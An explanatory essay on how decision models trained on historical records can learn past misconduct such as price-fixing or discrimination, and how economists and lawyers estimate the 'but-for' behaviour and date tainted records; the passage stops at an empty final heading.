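# Keeping models from learning misconduct embedded in historical behavioural data

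## How a model comes to copy the wrongdoing in its training records

Many AI systems learn to make decisions from records of decisions that people or firms made earlier. A lender trains a model on old loan files, a retailer on old prices, and a carmaker on hours of human driving. The approach is popular because the model can learn skills from the records without anyone having to write them out as rules. But it can also learn any misconduct the records contain. If the retailer spent some of those years in a price-fixing cartel, a model that learns to price as the retailer did will learn cartel prices, and customers may go on overpaying long after the cartel has broken up.

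One remedy is to estimate what the retailer would have charged without the cartel and train the model on those prices instead. Economists have worked on such estimates for decades because courts need them when a cartel's customers sue. Training a model on the estimated prices is a machine learning problem. No published method appears to cover both steps, so the link between them is inferred from how each field describes its own problem.

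### Logs, policies and two ways to learn from them

A behavioural log is a table of past decisions. Each row, or record, holds the situation someone faced, the action they took and often the outcome. For a seller, these might be the unit cost that week, the price and the profit. A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. A sales manager has one even if it has never been written down.

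Imitation learning trains a model to choose the actions seen in a log. It suits behaviour that is easy to show and hard to specify; *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the task as ordinary prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a regression from situations to actions, fitted to demonstrations that may come from the logged work of a human operator. Where the action is a number, as a price is, the usual measure of error is the one that Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out. Take the squared distance between the model's action and the recorded one, average it over all M records, and adjust the model's parameters θ until the average is as small as possible:

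minimise over θ: (1/M) × Σ (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))²

Here sⱼ is the situation in record j, aⱼ is the recorded action, and f(sⱼ, θ) is what the model would do. The formula has no term for whether aⱼ was proper, so a cartel price counts as a right answer just as an honest price does. Santana openly states the assumption behind behavioural cloning, which is that the expert acts optimally. "Expert" is a technical term here. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) applies it to the "proficient agents" who supply the data. Calling them experts does little harm when a trained operator steers a robot arm in a laboratory, but in a company archive the expert is whoever had the job at the time.

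Offline reinforcement learning uses the outcomes as well. It trains a model to earn high rewards using only a fixed log, with no new trials. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes each record as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. One of Rawat's examples is a firm that inherits a decade of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running experiments on its customers. Training offline would save the firm money, because trying out prices in a live market is costly, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out.

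Even a method that seeks reward, rather than copying past conduct, usually stays close to that conduct in practice. A log contains no evidence about actions that nobody took, so a learner can greatly overestimate their rewards. In Rawat's simulated pricing problem, a method with no guard against such overestimates earned 24.7% of the best achievable return. Most practical methods therefore penalise or exclude actions that are rare in the log, which keeps the learner near the recorded behaviour. One of them, batch-constrained Q-learning, cannot discover the best action in a situation if the log never shows anyone taking it.

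In the log from an earlier version of the same simulation, the seller charged 10 about 85% of the time, whatever the state of demand or stock. Four learners trained on that log, one plain imitator and three more elaborate methods, all ended up charging 10 every time. That price was only a habit of the simulated seller and not improper, but a price that a cartel held for years would be the same kind of habit.

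### The price that nobody observed

The EU's Damages Directive, in *Subject Matter, Scope and Definitions*, defines a cartel as an agreement or concerted practice between two or more competitors to coordinate how they compete, for instance by fixing prices, sharing out customers or rigging bids. The overcharge is the price charged under the cartel minus the price the seller would have charged without it. EU law gives victims of such conduct a right to full compensation, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) recently restated, so a court eventually has to quantify the overcharge.

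Of the two prices, the invoice shows only the one charged. The other is the price that would have been charged without the agreement, in what van Dijk and Verboven call the "but-for" world in *Quantification of Damages*. Defining that world correctly is the main challenge of the exercise, according to the *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) from the CNMC, Spain's competition authority.

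The crudest estimates compare averages. In *Post-Cartel Pricing during Litigation*, Harrington describes a case in which buyers of steam turbine generators proposed measuring their loss as the difference between the average discount off list price during the conspiracy, 11%, and the average afterwards, 25.33%. This comparison attributes every change in price to the cartel, including changes caused by costs or demand. Economists have better methods, which use periods without collusion, similar markets or a model of the market.

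Someone training a pricing model on the same seller's log lacks the same number, which is the price the seller would have charged in a given situation without the cartel. This can be called the but-for target. For the period when the cartel ran, the log shows only what the seller did charge. A tainted record is a logged decision that was made during the misconduct or distorted by it, and a clean record is one believed to be free of the misconduct and its effects. The logged action can serve as the training target for a clean record, but someone has to estimate the target for a tainted one.

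A court needs a less detailed answer than a model does, usually a total or an average. In Harrington's simplified version of the damages formula, total damages over the cartel period equal the number of units sold multiplied by the gap between the average cartel price and one estimated but-for price. If the estimate is too high in March and too low in June, the errors can cancel. The law also allows some imprecision. *Quantifying damages* (2018), a briefing by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that claimants need not prove their loss "to the last cent", and the CNMC's guide says Spanish courts may estimate the amount where precision is practically impossible. A model, by contrast, learns from each record separately, so it needs a target for every row, and errors that vary with the situation become part of its policy.

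### Six rows of prices

In an invented example, a seller logs its unit cost and its price. Three rows of the log come from a period of honest competition and three from a period when the seller belonged to a cartel.

| Period | Unit cost | Price charged | Price under the clean rule | Overcharge | Price from one line fitted to all six rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 23.6 |
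| Clean | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 31.8 |
| Clean | 25 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Cartel | 25 | 44 | 35 | 9 | 40.0 |
| Cartel | 30 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 48.2 |
| Cartel | 35 | 56 | 45 | 11 | 56.4 |

The seller sets price = 10 + cost in the clean rows and price = 14 + 1.2 × cost in the cartel rows. A real trainer would know neither rule, but knowing both here makes it possible to measure how far the model goes wrong.

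Suppose the trainer doesn't know about the cartel and copies the seller's behaviour by fitting a single straight line to all six rows by least squares. The average cost is 25, the average price is 40 and the best slope is 1.64, so the line is price = −1 + 1.64 × cost. At a cost of 30, the copy charges 48.2, while the clean rule gives 40. The customer overpays by 8.2, more than four-fifths of the cartel's overcharge at that cost. At a cost of 35, the copy charges 56.4, more than the cartel did.

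The fitted slope of 1.64 is steeper than either seller's actual pricing. For each increase of 1 in cost, the honest seller raised its price by 1 and the cartel raised its price by 1.2. The fitted slope is steeper because the cartel happened to run while costs were high. Average cost was 20 in the clean rows and 30 in the cartel rows, while average price was 30 in the clean rows and 50 in the cartel rows. Between the two groups, price therefore rises by 2 for each 1 of cost, and half of that rise is overcharge. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slope between the groups, which has a weight of 60%, and the slopes within them, which have a weight of 20% each.

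Cost was the only explanatory variable in the data, so the fitted model treated the jump in price from the cartel's margin as a response to cost. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a cause that is correlated with one it includes, the fit attributes the omitted cause's effect to the included one. Economists who estimate cartel damages worry about the reverse case, where the effect of something else is attributed to the cartel. Van Dijk and Verboven give a hypothetical example in which imports begin to rise around the time a cartel ends. The imports would have lowered prices anyway, so an economist who leaves them out will attribute their effect to the end of the cartel and overstate the damages.

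The copy also gets honest prices wrong. At a cost of 15, it charges 23.6 where the honest seller charges 25, because the cartel rows tilt the line upward, which raises its prices at some costs and lowers them at others.

A more flexible model would not help. If it fit the log as closely as possible, it would charge 50 at a cost of 30, reproducing the overcharge in full. At a cost of 25, where the log has prices of both 35 and 44, minimising squared error would lead it to charge 39.5, a price that nobody charged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) make a similar observation about biased decisions in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*. They write that a powerful algorithm trained on such decisions will mimic the preferences of the historical decision-maker, and that "the more discriminative an algorithm is, the more discriminatory it might be".

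The six rows also show why an overcharge estimate that is good enough for a court may not be good enough for training. The overcharges are 9, 10 and 11. If the seller sold one unit at each price, the total is 30, and a court that found an average overcharge of 10 would award exactly the right sum. A trainer who subtracted 10 from each cartel price would get targets of 34, 40 and 46, when the right ones are 35, 40 and 45. The errors are small, but the corrected prices still rise by 1.2 for each 1 of cost, rather than by 1, so a model trained on them would lose most of the cartel's margin but keep its way of responding to costs.

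### Four places where misconduct can sit

In this log the misconduct is in the price column, which records the seller's actions and is the most obvious place to look. In a parallel example from lending, Chen and colleagues build a simplified bank that decides on loans from an applicant's race and income. One coefficient in the bank's rule raises the chance of approval for the favoured group at any given income. A model trained on the bank's approvals learns that preference too.

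The recorded situation can be tainted too. In the same simplified bank, income itself may depend on race, and then the favoured group does better on average even if the coefficient on race is zero. In the paper's other example, about university admissions, a girl scores 85 on a test but would have scored 95 with the schooling her family gave her brothers. An admissions officer who treats every 85 alike does not correct for the schooling she missed. A cartel among a firm's suppliers can distort prices in the same way. A firm that buys from colluding suppliers has higher costs, as the CNMC's guide explains, so its log would show an inflated unit cost beside a price set in good faith. A model that had learned the clean rule perfectly would still add 10 to that inflated cost.

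Rewards are a third place where misconduct can enter, and they matter most for offline reinforcement learning. Suppose a courier company scores each trip by the minutes saved, and its fastest drivers were speeding. A model trained to earn a high score will tend to favour speeding, because speeding raises the score. The six-row log has the same flaw if profit per unit is the reward. The seller made 10 on each unit in the clean rows and 19, 20 and 21 in the cartel rows, so the cartel's prices earn about twice the reward.

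The last place wrongdoing appears in the records is in how others respond. A seller's log reflects what rivals and customers did as well as what the seller did, and under a cartel the rivals were not trying to undercut anyone. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how rivals' responses can distort a firm's estimate of demand. In their model, each firm estimates demand from its own past prices and sales and ignores its competitors' prices. If those prices tend to rise with its own, customers have no cheaper seller to turn to and sales hardly fall. The firm then underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and charges too much.

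The firms in Baek and colleagues' model do not form a cartel. Their prices come to move together through separate updates, and simulations calibrated to rental housing in Greater Boston gave the same broad result. A cartel makes prices move together by agreement, so its logs should be at least as biased. In the model's demand equation, a firm's sales fall by b for each unit it adds to its own price and rise by c for each unit its rivals add on average to theirs. When all the firms raise prices in step, the log therefore shows sales falling by only b − c per unit. If a firm relied on that figure and later raised its price alone, its sales would fall by b per unit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses how pricing programs can also reach high prices by trial and error against one another, which cleaning an old log would not prevent.

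## Deciding what acceptable behaviour would have been

In the invented log, one cartel row has a unit cost of 30 and a price of 50, where the clean rule gives 40. Other prices could also be right. In the textbook model of perfect competition, rivalry drives the price down to cost, which is 30 here. A consumer group might accept a margin of 5, which gives 35. We can't tell from the log which price a model ought to learn, because each meets a different standard. Someone has to choose a standard before using statistics to estimate the price that meets it.

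*Quantifying antitrust damages* (Komninos, 2009), a study for the European Commission, divides the work of economists who advise courts into two stages. The expert first works out what would have happened without the infringement, then converts the difference between that and what did happen into a sum of money. The study describes the first stage as often the central one.

### The rule in damages law

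In 1954, France's Court of Cassation stated the general rule that compensation should leave victims as well placed as if nobody had wronged them (quoted in *How should economic damage be assessed?*, 2024). Article 3 of the EU's Damages Directive (in *Subject Matter, Scope and Definitions*) applies the same test to breaches of competition law and adds that compensation must not exceed the harm. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, describes a but-for world in which the defendant acts properly instead of unlawfully. That world differs from the real one only in the harmful act and its reasonably foreseeable economic consequences.

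"Everything else" includes lawful high prices. The seller in the log earned a margin of 10 when it was competing honestly, perhaps because it had few rivals or a popular product. The correction keeps that margin, so the but-for target in the cartel row is 40. Komninos's list of market models that can supply a but-for price includes both perfect competition and oligopoly, in which a few sellers can charge more than cost without any agreement. The right model is the one that fits the market. A trainer may have good reasons to prefer 30, but that target would remove the seller's lawful margin as well as the effect of the cartel.

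The rule also stops an expert from blaming the defendant for too much. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), cable television customers alleged that Comcast had reduced competition in four ways. The trial court let them proceed on only one, but their expert's model estimated the combined effect of all four. The US Supreme Court rejected the model because the method "identifies damages that are not the result of the wrong", a passage that Allen and colleagues quote. A trainer would make the same mistake by treating the whole gap between the seller's cartel prices and a cheaper shop's prices as overcharge.

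More than one lawful act may be a plausible replacement for an unlawful one. Allen and colleagues give a hypothetical case about a copier firm whose long-term contracts unlawfully kept rivals out. The rival's expert assumes no contracts at all, while the copier firm's expert assumes medium-term contracts, which would have been lawful and kept most customers with the firm. The two assumptions lead to very different damages, and the choice between them is generally a legal question, on which each expert follows counsel's instructions.

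In another of their examples, an agent agrees to sell a farm for a 6% fee and spends 1,000 dollars on listing it. A buyer offers the asking price of 1,000,000 dollars, but the owner breaks the promise and backs out. The agent has lost 60,000 dollars if the but-for world is one where the owner kept the promise, but only 1,000 dollars if it is one where the two never made a contract. Anyone training a customer-service model on the messages of a firm that promised quick refunds and didn't pay them would face the same choice. The corrected record could show the refund arriving on time or an agent who never promised a quick refund, and the two versions would teach the model quite different habits.

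A court assessing damages works out what position the victim would have been in without the wrong, but someone training a model needs to know what the wrongdoer should have done instead. For an overcharge, these questions have nearly the same answer, since the customer's loss on each unit depends directly on the price the seller charged. For other wrongs, a court can compensate the victim without deciding exactly what the defendant should have done, but the trainer still has to decide this.

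### When there was never a clean period

The but-for world of a cartel is hypothetical, but it usually resembles a real market. The same seller may have competed honestly a few years earlier, or similar sellers may be doing so in a neighbouring country. The price the seller would have charged without the cartel is then also an acceptable price, at least by the standards of competition law.

When misconduct is normal, what people would have done differs from what they should have done. Suppose a courier firm pressed its drivers to speed, in a town where nearly everyone drives at 35 in a 30 zone. Other drivers' records suggest that the couriers would have driven at 35 without the pressure, but the lawful speed was at most 30. Even damages law doesn't simply use the most likely alternative, since in Allen and colleagues' but-for world the defendant acts properly.

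Long-standing discrimination makes acceptable behaviour even harder to determine. A bank that has always favoured one group has no records of fair lending, and its competitors' records may be no better. Asking literally what would have happened without racial discrimination does not help much, because the answer would require a different history of schools, neighbourhoods and family wealth, in which many of today's applicants would never have been born. That history has no real comparator, so the trainer has to specify a hypothetical world.

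Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, offer such a specification, which they call the fictitious, normatively desired (FiND) world. In this world, protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome that the model predicts, either directly or through other features. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law or society rules out as a basis for a decision.

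Much of ethnicity's effect is indirect. The paper's example uses COMPAS, a data set about American criminal defendants, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. A defendant's list of prior offences helps to predict this. But if the police stop one ethnic group more often, its members will also have longer lists, and deleting the ethnicity column won't shorten them. Bothmann and colleagues therefore adjust the lists themselves, by mapping each record into an approximation of the FiND world. For one 63-year-old non-white man, the adjustment cut the number of priors from 23 to 15. His predicted probability of reoffending fell from 0.83 to 0.30, partly because his list was shorter and partly because a model trained on adjusted records gave priors less weight. Across the non-white defendants in the test data, predictions fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, although they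 rose for 24% of the group.

Bothmann and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, and it would be hard to treat them as more than that, because nobody has data from the FiND world to check the 0.30 against. An economist studying a cartel also estimates something unseen, but can at least test the method on periods without collusion, when the price is known.

### Whose effects to remove

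Both worlds represent what would have happened without a particular cause. In damages law, that cause is the defendant's conduct, whereas the FiND world excludes the effects of the protected attribute, whoever brought them about.

Chen and colleagues built a simplified model of a bank with a biased approval rule and applicants whose incomes depend on race. On the damages approach, a trainer would remove the bank's bias but leave incomes alone, because the bank did not set its applicants' wages. On the FiND approach, the trainer would adjust the incomes too. The but-for target for the same loan file can therefore be a refusal under the damages approach and an approval under the FiND approach.

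Some researchers take a position in between and remove only the causal paths they judge unfair. Bothmann and colleagues reject this, arguing that it does not reflect what many current laws require, though they accept that the laws may change. They also leave aside affirmative action, in which a decision-maker deliberately gives weight to the protected attribute. They think people outside machine learning should decide three things before any training: which attributes are protected, what makes two people equal for the task at hand, and how the treatment should depend on that. In lending, for example, two people might count as equal if they are equally likely to repay, and a loan might be approved if that probability is above a set cut-off.

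The damages approach seems the better starting point when a firm wants to stop repeating its own offence, because it requires less speculation and stays closer to what the firm can be held responsible for. Its weakness is that a bank with a neutral rule can still turn unequal incomes into unequal lending. Whether the bank should address that matters, but it is a question of lending policy, and the bank can't answer it by estimating its past misconduct.

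### Controls that the wrongdoer set

An analyst normally isolates the effect of misconduct by holding the legitimate influences constant. A US appeals court described the method in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), a case about the pay of female academics. According to the passage in the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), the analyst first specifies all possible "legitimate" factors that could explain a difference in treatment. The analyst then predicts what a similarly situated employee should receive, which is effectively a but-for target, and compares this with what the employee actually received.

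Trouble arises when the employer controlled one of the supposedly legitimate factors. Job rank is the usual example. It explains a great deal of pay, but the employer decides who gets promoted, and may have discriminated there. Lawyers and statisticians call such a control a tainted variable. (It is a column of the data, whereas a tainted record is a row.)

Take an invented firm with ten men and ten women, all equally qualified. Senior staff earn 60 and junior staff earn 40.

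| | Senior staff | Junior staff | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 | 2 | 56 |
| Women | 2 | 8 | 44 |

Women earn 12 less than men on average. But men and women of the same rank earn the same, so a regression that controls for rank estimates the effect of sex as zero. The firm discriminated only through promotion, and controlling for rank hides this. A model trained to set pay from rank would learn a rule that looks fair, 60 for seniors and 40 for juniors, but women would still earn 12 less on average.

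Leaving rank out is not always right. If the eight senior men had earned promotion through longer experience, the gap would be legitimate, and an analyst who dropped rank without controlling for experience would wrongly attribute the gap to discrimination. In *Ottaviani*, the plaintiffs wanted academic rank left out of the regression, but the courts accepted it as a control because the plaintiffs had not shown that the university awarded rank unfairly. A sensible approach is to study promotion separately, using facts that the employer did not control, such as education and experience before hiring.

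An analyst who is sure that the promotions were discriminatory must still decide what the firm would have done without discrimination, and the table is consistent with two answers. If the firm had only ten senior posts and shared them fairly, women would hold five of them and both groups would average 50. If the firm would instead have promoted women at the same rate as men, both groups would average 56 and the wage bill would rise from 1,000 to 1,120.

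*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) shows the same argument from the lender's side, using a made-up mortgage case. A model gives an applicant called Amina a 0.3 probability of repaying, against an estimated 0.97 in a world without gender effects. The bank could reply that much of the gap comes through her career path (her field of study and whether she held a leadership job), which it considers a valid reason. The paper's method splits the gap into parts, so a court that accepted this reason could see how much of the gap remained. In Amina's case, some does. The method doesn't establish whether the reason is valid.

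Price logs can contain tainted variables too. Suppose a cartel fixed its members' list prices and each seller kept giving customers its usual percentage discount. An analyst who controls for list price will wrongly conclude that the cartel had no effect, because the discounts never changed. Unit cost is a safer control, unless the sellers' own suppliers were also colluding.

### Whether the question makes sense

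All this assumes that one can remove the effect of race or sex and still have something meaningful left. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, disputes this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She criticises a common definition of discrimination, under which an employer discriminates if it would have treated a Black applicant better had the applicant been white and otherwise identical.

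That definition works only if race can change while everything else about the person stays the same, and Kohler-Hausmann argues that it can't. On this account, racial categories are made up of social relations and meanings, including how institutions have sorted people and what others have come to expect of them. An analyst who holds all of that fixed can change little except skin colour, and discrimination is about much more than that. But if those relations and meanings change too, the two applicants are no longer otherwise identical. The analyst needs a view of what race is and which treatment is wrong before deciding what to hold fixed, and the counterfactual can't provide that view.

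Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of degree treats them as separate things, with the first causing the second. If expectations about what women study are part of what makes sex a social category, the arrow misdescribes the relation, and it is unclear what deleting it would mean.

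One reply is to study the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggest in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). Experimenters can create this counterfactual by sending employers identical CVs under different names. However, it covers only the moment of decision, not whatever shaped the CV, and a name may suggest social class as well as race. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), instead break race into components such as dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change within a person's life.

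The FiND world avoids part of the difficulty. Under counterfactual fairness, an earlier idea, one has to work out what a model would predict if the same person belonged to another group, for example if Amina were a man. In the FiND world the person stays in the same group, but membership no longer has any effects. Somebody still has to draw the causal arrows before deleting them, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point stands. It most weakens any claim to have discovered the fair outcome. Bothmann and colleagues can concede much of it, since they call their world fictitious and say that it rests on norms, and Kohler-Hausmann concludes that the norms have to come first.

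The objection is much weaker against price-fixing, because a cartel is an agreement that particular people made and could have refused. Without it, the seller would still be recognisably the same firm, with the same costs and products, and the first three rows of the log record that firm's prices without the cartel. Designing the CV experiment to give an equally good comparison takes some ingenuity.

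A weaker version of the worry does apply to cartels. As the copier example showed, "no agreement" doesn't fully describe a market, because sellers who don't collude may compete fiercely or may lawfully follow one another's prices. A cartel also shapes more of its industry the longer it runs. If it has lasted for the industry's whole life, it may have influenced which firms exist and what they make, and the but-for world is then nearly as remote as a history without discrimination.

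### What to write down before estimating

Damages experts get much of their standard of acceptable behaviour from statutes and counsel. A trainer usually has neither, so it makes sense to write down the choices before seeing any estimates, when nobody yet knows which choice gives the convenient answer. This advice is an inference from the two literatures, not an established procedure.

The first entry is the conduct to remove and what replaces it. For the log, this might be "the agreement on prices; the seller sets its own price as it did in the clean period". Removing the cartel gives targets of 35, 40 and 45. Suppose an investigation later finds that colluding suppliers had added 5 to the unit cost in each cartel row. If the trainer decides to remove that misconduct too, the costs become 20, 25 and 30, and the same clean rule gives targets of 30, 35 and 40.

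The next step is to consider indirect effects. Allen and colleagues note that an expert can ignore the wider market when a few goods are stolen, because the theft doesn't move the market price, but not when a scheme shuts out competitors. In their printer cartridge example, an excluded rival claims the profits it would have made at the prevailing price, and the defendant answers that other sellers would have entered too and pushed the price down. A trainer has to state whether the but-for market includes such entrants. The same page should list any control variable that the wrongdoer could have influenced, with a reason for keeping or dropping it.

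The last choice is which way to err. EU law favours cartel victims on whether they were harmed, but not on how much. Wurmnest's *Assessing Antitrust Damages in Follow-On Actions Against Cartels* explains that courts must presume that a cartel caused harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, but the presumption establishes only that the harm was more than zero. A few countries go further and presume a figure, 10% in Hungary and Latvia and 20% in Romania. Most do not, which Wurmnest thinks is reasonable because cartels differ widely in their effects.

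Taking a presumed overcharge of 20% off each price in the log gives 35.2, 40 and 44.8, almost exactly the right targets, though the close match is an accident of the invented numbers. Taking off 10% gives 39.6, 45 and 50.4, which leaves about half the overcharge in place. It also matters which price the percentage is based on. In Komninos's example, the cartel price is 125 euros and the but-for price is 100, so the overcharge is 20% of the cartel price but 25% of the but-for price. A trainer who took 25% off the cartel price would get 93.75 euros instead of 100.

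A court's error moves money between two parties over a period that has ended, whereas a model repeats its error with every new customer. Suppose the evidence puts the but-for price between 38 and 42 when the seller's cost is 30. A target of 42 could make customers overpay by up to 4 on each sale, while a target of 38 could cost the seller as much. A firm that took part in a cartel has good reason to choose the lower end. It should still record its best estimate, 40, separately from the 2 it subtracted for caution, so that anyone with better evidence can later revise the estimate without guessing how much of the target was policy.

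## Finding which records are tainted

Some misconduct is visible in the record itself and can be found without statistics, such as a courier's log that shows a speed of 35 on a road with a limit of 30. Price-fixing is harder to spot. The invented log has two rows with a unit cost of 25, one priced at 35 and the other at 44. The second price was set by an agreement, but the row doesn't show this, since a margin of 19 could be lawful. The trainer has to find out when the cartel was raising prices, which economists call cartel dating, and label the rows to match.

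### Dates from documents

Competition authorities usually state a cartel's dates to the day. In 2008 the European Commission fined a European cartel in sodium chlorate, a chemical for bleaching wood pulp. The Commission's evidence began with a meeting in Helsinki in September 1994. The Commission set the cartel's end at 9 February 2000, when one member denounced the cartel at a trade association meeting.

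*Cartel Dating* (Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel, 2016) explains why a cartel's official start and end dates are less reliable than they look. Authorities take them from minutes, emails and confessions, and often use the day of a raid as the end date. Many confessions come through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the fine for a cartel member that comes forward. A leniency applicant wants a long period on the record, because the amnesty covers only what it has admitted, while other defendants want a short one. The authority may leave out early meetings that it suspects but couldn't prove on appeal, and in a settlement the parties can negotiate the period.

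Even an accurate date is for the agreement, not its effect on prices. EU law forbids price-fixing whether or not it works, so the authority doesn't have to show when prices rose. Prices may rise months after the first meeting, because existing contracts have to run out, and may stay high after the last meeting for the same reason or because former members keep them up to hide what they did. Since the agreement and its effects can each taint a record, a trainer needs the dates of both.

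### A break test, step by step

Suppose the six rows of the log are in date order, and the trainer suspects a cartel but doesn't know when it started. To find when a cartel's effects began and ended, economists look for sudden price shifts that costs and demand don't explain.

The trainer first models price as a base level plus a multiple of cost. The base level may shift once, while the multiple stays the same. For each possible shift date, the trainer fits this model by least squares and adds up the squared gaps between the fitted and actual prices.

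| Base level shifts after row | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| No shift | 49.6 |
| 1 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45.1 |
| 5 | 49.2 |

The best date is after row 3, when the cartel began. A small error remains because the cartel also responded more steeply to cost, which this model does not allow for.

Adding a shift always improves the fit a little, so the trainer has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure is an F-statistic, which here is the fall in error (48.6) divided by the remaining error per spare data point (1.0 ÷ 3), or about 146. For a date chosen in advance, a value above about 10 would be significant at the 5% level. The threshold has to be higher here because the trainer tried five dates and kept the best, which makes a large value more likely by chance. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron worked out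 thresholds for long series, including those with several breaks. For shorter or slow-moving series, Boswijk and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which means simulating many series without a break and seeing how large the statistic gets by chance. Six rows are too few for a reliable test of either kind.

The model has to include costs, because if an honest seller's costs jumped in one month, its prices would jump too, and a test on prices alone would detect a break.

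Boswijk and colleagues applied the method to 156 monthly prices of sodium chlorate, from 1993 to 2005. Their model included electricity and labour costs, pulp production, the industry's capacity and the prices of the previous two months. They found two breaks, in January 1995 and February 2002. The first fits the documents, since the members who met in September 1994 were discussing prices for the following year. The second came two years after the cartel's official end, but it marks only when the cartel's effect on prices began to weaken. Actual prices did not match estimated competitive prices until February 2003. A trainer with this log should treat everything from September 1994 to February 2003 as tainted, which is three years more than the official period.

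The result calls for some caution, partly because it depended on how far apart the breaks had to be. When the minimum gap was 10% of the sample, the statistic for two breaks was 27.3, well above the bootstrap threshold of 12.7. At 15%, it was 8.4, below the threshold of 11.8. This may be because 15% is about 23 months and the first break falls only two years into the data. Two of the three economists had also served as experts for the company that was suing the cartel and supplied the prices. Finally, no break test can identify a cause, since a new tax or a factory fire can also shift prices, so someone still has to match the break to the documents.

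### What invoices add

German cement producers had divided up their market since at least the early 1990s. In November 2001 one cartel member, Readymix, announced that it would supply its own concrete plants instead of letting other members do so. It began in February 2002, and the others treated this as a breach. The authorities raided 30 companies that July.

Economists later obtained about 340,000 invoice lines from 36 of the producers' customers. For each month around the breakdown, they compared the average price over the previous 12 months with the average over the next 12. The public price index first showed a significant fall at January 2002. The invoices showed one at November 2001, which suggests some large customers got cheaper cement before the index fell. The earlier date is less certain, because the 12 months after November 2001 include most of 2002, when prices were certainly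 falling.

The public index was late and, more seriously, cartel members could influence it. Each producer voluntarily reported one representative sale a month, so members could choose which sale to report. The index also left out rebates. Estimates of the overcharge based on the index ranged from 20.3% to 26.5%, while one regression on the invoices put it at about 17 euros a tonne, or roughly 30% of the average price after the breakdown. A trainer who uses official statistics to decide which records are clean should find out who supplied the statistics.

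Analysts can also use invoices to set separate dates for each customer. A buyer on a long contract may have kept paying the cartel price for a year after a buyer without such a contract stopped, so a single end date would mislabel some of one buyer's records.

### Screens on bids

Break tests need a long run of comparable prices. In public procurement each road or bridge is a different job, so economists compare the bids within a single tender. Members of a bid-rigging cartel choose a winner in advance, and the others submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. Cover bids tend to cluster just above the winning one. The best-known screen, or statistic for detecting such patterns, is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. In road-building tenders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, it averaged 3.3% while a cartel ran and 9.5% afterwards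 (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020, *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*).

Bids from firms outside the cartel can hide the pattern. Four cartel bids of 100, 102, 103 and 104 have a coefficient of variation of 1.7%, but a fifth bid of 120 from an honest firm raises it to 7.6%, and the tender looks competitive. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculated their screens for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender, so the group of four cartel bids here would still show 1.7%. They gave the results to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on tenders from two other Swiss cartels.

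When every bidder belonged to the cartel, the models classified 81% to 83% of tenders correctly. When outsiders also bid, the figure ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the model and on how many bidders were outsiders. An older rule with fixed cut-offs detected only 9% to 15% of the rigged tenders that included outsiders.

Those results date from 2020, and later work has focused on whether a screen trained in one market works in another. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) linked tenders that had mostly the same bidders, so that their model could use evidence about one tender when classifying others linked to it. In markets it was not trained on, the model averaged 91% accuracy across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, and 84% across twelve markets in a wider set of countries. It did poorly on an American milk cartel,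 whose bids were spread out much like honest bids.

The share of rigged tenders left in the training data after screening depends on how common rigging is, as well as on the screen's accuracy. Suppose a screen correctly classifies 83% of rigged tenders and 83% of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, 17 of them pass as clean alongside 747 honest ones, so about 2% of the supposedly clean set is tainted. If 500 are rigged, 85 pass alongside 415 honest ones, and the tainted share is 17%.

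Some logs record only who bid and who won. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) devised a screen for such logs and applied it to 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines. It looks for pairs of firms in which one keeps losing to the other. If two firms meet in ten tenders with four bidders each, and every bidder is equally likely to win, the probability that a given one of the two wins at least eight is about 0.0004. The screen found 8,728 of these recurrent-loser relationships. Two of the three offices that investigators had referred for bid rigging were among the twelve with the highest share of suspicious tenders in 2023–2025. But a firm with lower costs would also keep beating the same rival, and Villamil and Kertész write that bidding outcomes alone cannot establish collusion.

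### A cartel that looked competitive

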